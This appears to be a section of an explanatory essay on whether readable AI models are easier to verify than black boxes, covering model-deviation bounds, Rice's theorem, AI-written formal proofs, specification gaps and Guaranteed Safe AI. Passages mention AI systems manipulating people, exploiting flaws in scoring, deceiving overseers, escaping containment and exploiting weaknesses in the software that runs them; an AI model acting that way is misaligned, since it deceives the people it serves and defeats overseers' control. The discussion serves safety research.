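Suppose a bank trusts a tree that puts the risk of default at 30% for incomes below $30,000 and 10% for the rest. A new tree puts the risk at 50% if the loan is more than four times the applicant's income. Otherwise, it puts the risk at 20% for incomes below $50,000 and 5% for the rest. Together, the two trees divide all possible applicants into five groups.

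| Income | Loan over four times income? | Trusted tree | New tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | Yes | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Below $30,000 | No | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| $30,000 or more | Yes | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| $30,000 to $49,999 | No | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| $50,000 or more | No | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

Five comparisons therefore prove that the trees never differ by more than 40 points, even for kinds of applicants that do not appear in any data. For two trees with 1,000 leaves each, a computer needs at most a million comparisons.

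Additive models are also easy to check, because each feature has its own curve. If the trusted model gives everyone the same score, a computer can find the highest and lowest points of each curve separately. With ten features of 100 values each, that takes 1,000 evaluations, while trying every combination would take 10²⁰. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues can bound the deviation but not always calculate it exactly, and for neural networks they offer only general methods that don't use the model's structure.

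This is more direct evidence for Rudin's view than most, because the same structure that makes these models readable also makes the worst case easy to find. But Wei and colleagues warn that a large deviation isn't necessarily dangerous. In the example, the new tree may be correct to classify large loans as risky, and an expert would have to decide. A small deviation can also be misleading, because both models can make the same mistake.

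### Restricting how people build a system

Byrnes asked what people who object to inscrutable networks would use instead. One commenter replied that in any field, people get a secure and complicated product by restricting how they build it, and that building it by any method that works and trying to secure it afterwards usually fails. A programmer who uses a suitable formal language can often prove quite easily that a program is secure, while proving even simple things about an unknown program file from the internet can be extremely hard. The commenter thought some methods could reliably produce harmless AI, but doubted that anyone could prove the 175 billion numbers in GPT-3 safe.

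Backdoors, an example from the same discussion, are easy for programmers to keep out of their own code but may be impossible for them to rule out in someone else's. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that is certain to stop, but sometimes impossible in practice to tell whether an unfamiliar program will. Even a rule as simple as the Collatz rule can raise a hard question, and a search that accepts any working program may return one that depends on such a question. The remedy is to search only among programs that can't contain such questions.

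### Rice's theorem

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 supports this advice. It shows that no checker can correctly decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever outputting the command "delete".

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs "delete". Take any program P and build a program Q that runs P, discards P's output, and then outputs "delete". Q outputs "delete" exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

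The theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs. Flint's sorting program, for example, is easy to prove correct. A checker can also return "don't know", and a developer can reject every program that gets this result. The theorem doesn't apply to a language too limited to express arbitrary programs. A tree with 4,096 leaves can do at most 4,096 different things, and a computer can check them all.

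Banning endless loops doesn't always limit a language enough to make its programs checkable. For example, a program can take a number n, run another program P for n steps, and output "delete" if P has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it outputs "delete" for some n only if P eventually stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every P. The designer must also limit the inputs or the arithmetic. The proof for toy Pong works because it uses linear formulas and at most 40 steps. Limiting the inputs also helps with the Collatz conjecture, which computers have confirmed for every starting number up to 2⁷¹, including every number that fits in 64 bits.

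Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a neural network of fixed size either, because the network performs a fixed number of simple operations. But checking the network can take too long. If each of 300 units can be on or off, there may be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to try one by one. Solvers can skip most of them but may still run out of time, as happened in the comparison with VIPER. Rice's theorem is therefore a reason to avoid searching all Python programs, as RHO and Ruthenis's plan do, but not to prefer trees to networks.

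### Proofs written by machines

The example of the unknown program file is less convincing than it was in 2025. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers hadn't written these libraries with proofs in mind. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before the proofs could succeed. Verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, once took 20 person-years.

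The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each test program, far more than anyone will read. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker checks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. It therefore doesn't matter if the model that wrote the proof is a black box, or even dishonest. A person only has to understand the statement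 that the proof establishes.

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. In October 2026 the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running an ordinary kind of x86 program file. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says they combined leading AI models with guidance from human experts. The proof is about the compiled file, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

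These results show that restricting how a system is built is not always necessary. But the libraries are still much easier to reason about than a trained network of similar size, because people wrote them as functions with definite purposes. The absence of crashes is also a property that anyone can state for any program. Even if proofs are easy to produce, we still need a formal statement of what it would mean for an AI adviser to be harmless.

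### What a proof leaves out

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and modelling the program's surroundings. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise part of the company's software, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't show whether the remaining code is correct.

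A proof can also omit a part that the program relies on. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a sharply critical post, describes a verified encryption library from the company Cryspen that produced wrong outputs because one of its internal components had a bug. The post argues that people whose encryption failed don't care which layer had the bug.

The specification may be wrong even when everything else is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that methods for translating plain-language requirements into formal ones usually produce the right form but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance.

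VIPER's second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, shows how easily a system can meet its specification without achieving the intended goal. Both the network and the tree got a perfect score, but neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling at the target position, because the score only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To prove stability, Bastani and colleagues had to train another tree from a different teacher, and that proof covers only states close to the target. They also proved that the pole doesn't fall when the cart is moving, but only for ten steps and using a simplified linear model of the physics.

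For a pole on a cart, engineers can improve the model until it is close enough to reality. Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this for a general AI. He argues that nobody can prove what such a system will do in the real world, because the real world won't be in the proof system.

### Advising and manipulating people

Byrnes also thinks that the properties that matter most for safety have little to do with how a system stores its knowledge. His examples include the difference between advising a person and manipulating them, and the difference between an ingenious solution and one that exploits a flaw in how people score the result. He invites sceptics to suppose that the world-model is a causal diagram, like the one for the wet pavement. He expects them to learn almost nothing about either difference from the diagram's format, however long they think about it.

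Mayer replies that knowing how a system stores concepts would make new safeguards possible. For instance, an algorithm could identify the smallest set of concepts needed for a task and let the system use only those. A system that designs bolts might then have access to the concepts of metal and force but not to those of human psychology, even if its world-model contained both. Mayer accepts that this would be imperfect.

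Byrnes answers that knowledge of people is useful for ambitious tasks. For example, the best way to develop a better solar cell may include persuading people to provide more money and equipment. Leaving people out of the training data is also a problem, because an algorithm that learns about cars by watching a street will also learn about the people in it. If the designers put knowledge of people in a separate module, it can reappear in other modules, because the system has to learn from unlabelled data.

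Mayer's other suggestion is to limit how many steps ahead the system searches for a plan. Someone who understands the search can see what this limit means, whereas a limit on a black box's computing power is much harder to interpret. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and that it may need fewer than a safe one. For example, a household robot could safely silence a smoke alarm by finding the burning toast, removing it and opening a window, but a one-step limit would allow only the dangerous plan of taking out the battery.

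Mayer's proposals would probably make some failures less likely, and the toy Pong repair shows that understanding a system helps people fix it. But a commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* notes that a safe system has to avoid every kind of failure, while a well-understood design may block only particular kinds. One such design is a system that can't assign extreme probabilities, and so can't be manipulated by a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for a small favour.

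Another idea from the discussion with Byrnes is to make only the system's goals readable and accept an unreadable world-model. The designers would then have to express goals such as kindness in concepts the system has learned, and its concept of kindness may differ from theirs. A strange belief can also turn a clear goal into strange behaviour. For example, a system whose goal is to have more paperclips made might come to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will make paperclips if it does something bizarre.

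### Systems that keep learning

A guarantee about a class holds only while the system stays in the class. The delivery robot can keep learning without exceeding its speed limit as long as learning changes only the weights of g. If learning can also change the code that takes the minimum, the guarantee no longer holds. Segerie and Gédéon would avoid this problem by releasing a program that doesn't learn after the audit.

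Mayer would keep the algorithms fixed but let the world-model change. The proposed restrictions are partly meant to exclude a world-model that predicts a hostile person or machine so precisely that it contains a working copy, which might then try to escape. Byrnes considers this risk exotic and fairly easy to reduce. He worries more about the ordinary case, in which every part works as designed and the system as a whole makes a plan to wipe out humanity.

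Cole Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that safety depends on what an algorithm optimises, which isn't necessarily easier to determine when the algorithm is short. A language model has an exact and simple training objective, which is to predict the next word accurately. But the trained model may contain a process that optimises for something else, and Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

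An older plan was to prove that an AI would keep its original goals however much it rewrote itself. According to a participant in the discussion with Byrnes, this was Eliezer Yudkowsky's early hope for safe AI. The proof would cover every later version, so nobody would need to read the final system. Another participant thought that people would need AI that could greatly speed up the mathematics, and that such AI existed or nearly did. The recent proofs about software make that more plausible, though someone would still have to state the right goals.

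### Risks that readable code does not remove

Segerie and Gédéon consider their argument that readable AI would be safe a bit weaker than their argument that it is feasible. They list several risks:

- The international agreement to keep powerful black boxes in laboratories could easily break down.
- Someone could steal the finished code and use it to do harm.
- Plain code might run so fast, or learn from so little data, that AI suddenly became much more powerful and people lost control of it.
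- The program might learn the wrong goal, such as "go to the right" instead of "reach the coin" in a game where the coin is always on the right.
- A very capable system might deceive its overseers so thoroughly that reviewers miss it. Segerie and Gédéon assume as a working hypothesis that they can neglect this risk.

A reviewer has a good chance of spotting the wrong goal, since code for moving right looks different from code for moving toward a coin. Readability doesn't help with theft or a sudden gain in power, and could make both worse. Byrnes makes the same objection to Mayer's project. If researchers found an efficient, understandable algorithm for general intelligence, many people might be able to run it, which would make it much harder to govern. Mayer agrees that nobody should publish such an algorithm, and that ideally nobody should run it before they know how to steer it.

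### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and other researchers set out Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove that AI systems are safe. Each system has a world-model that predicts what the AI's actions will do, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world-model. The proof may also give an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI itself can be a black box, as g is in the speed example, but people have to be able to check the world-model and the specification.

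Segerie and Gédéon say their plan is similar, except that they want transparency instead of proof. In 2024 they expected readable code to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs about it, but that advantage has shrunk a great deal for properties such as the absence of crashes. They also argued that formal proofs are often unreliable because the model has to be very detailed and extremely close to reality, which is still true. Still, they concede that proofs inside giant simulations are the only way they know to rule out deep deception by a general superhuman system.

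By late 2026 the verifier was by far the most advanced of the three parts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that no current method for verifying agents' plans has all five properties of an ideal method: never approving an unsafe plan, never rejecting a safe one, working at scale, capturing what the requirements mean, and leaving the agent useful.

The most mature method in the survey checks an agent's actions while the agent is running. It is the only one that companies have shown working in real products, but its guarantee, like that of the cap on the robot's speed, covers only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead the agents to complete their tasks safely.

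For now, proofs may be more useful for protecting the software around an AI. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It notes that AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them, and that proofs can rule out whole classes of weakness, though not every risk. Segerie and Gédéon's plan depends on such software to keep a powerful black box inside a laboratory. A specification for this software can refer to memory and network connections, which are far easier to define than manipulation.
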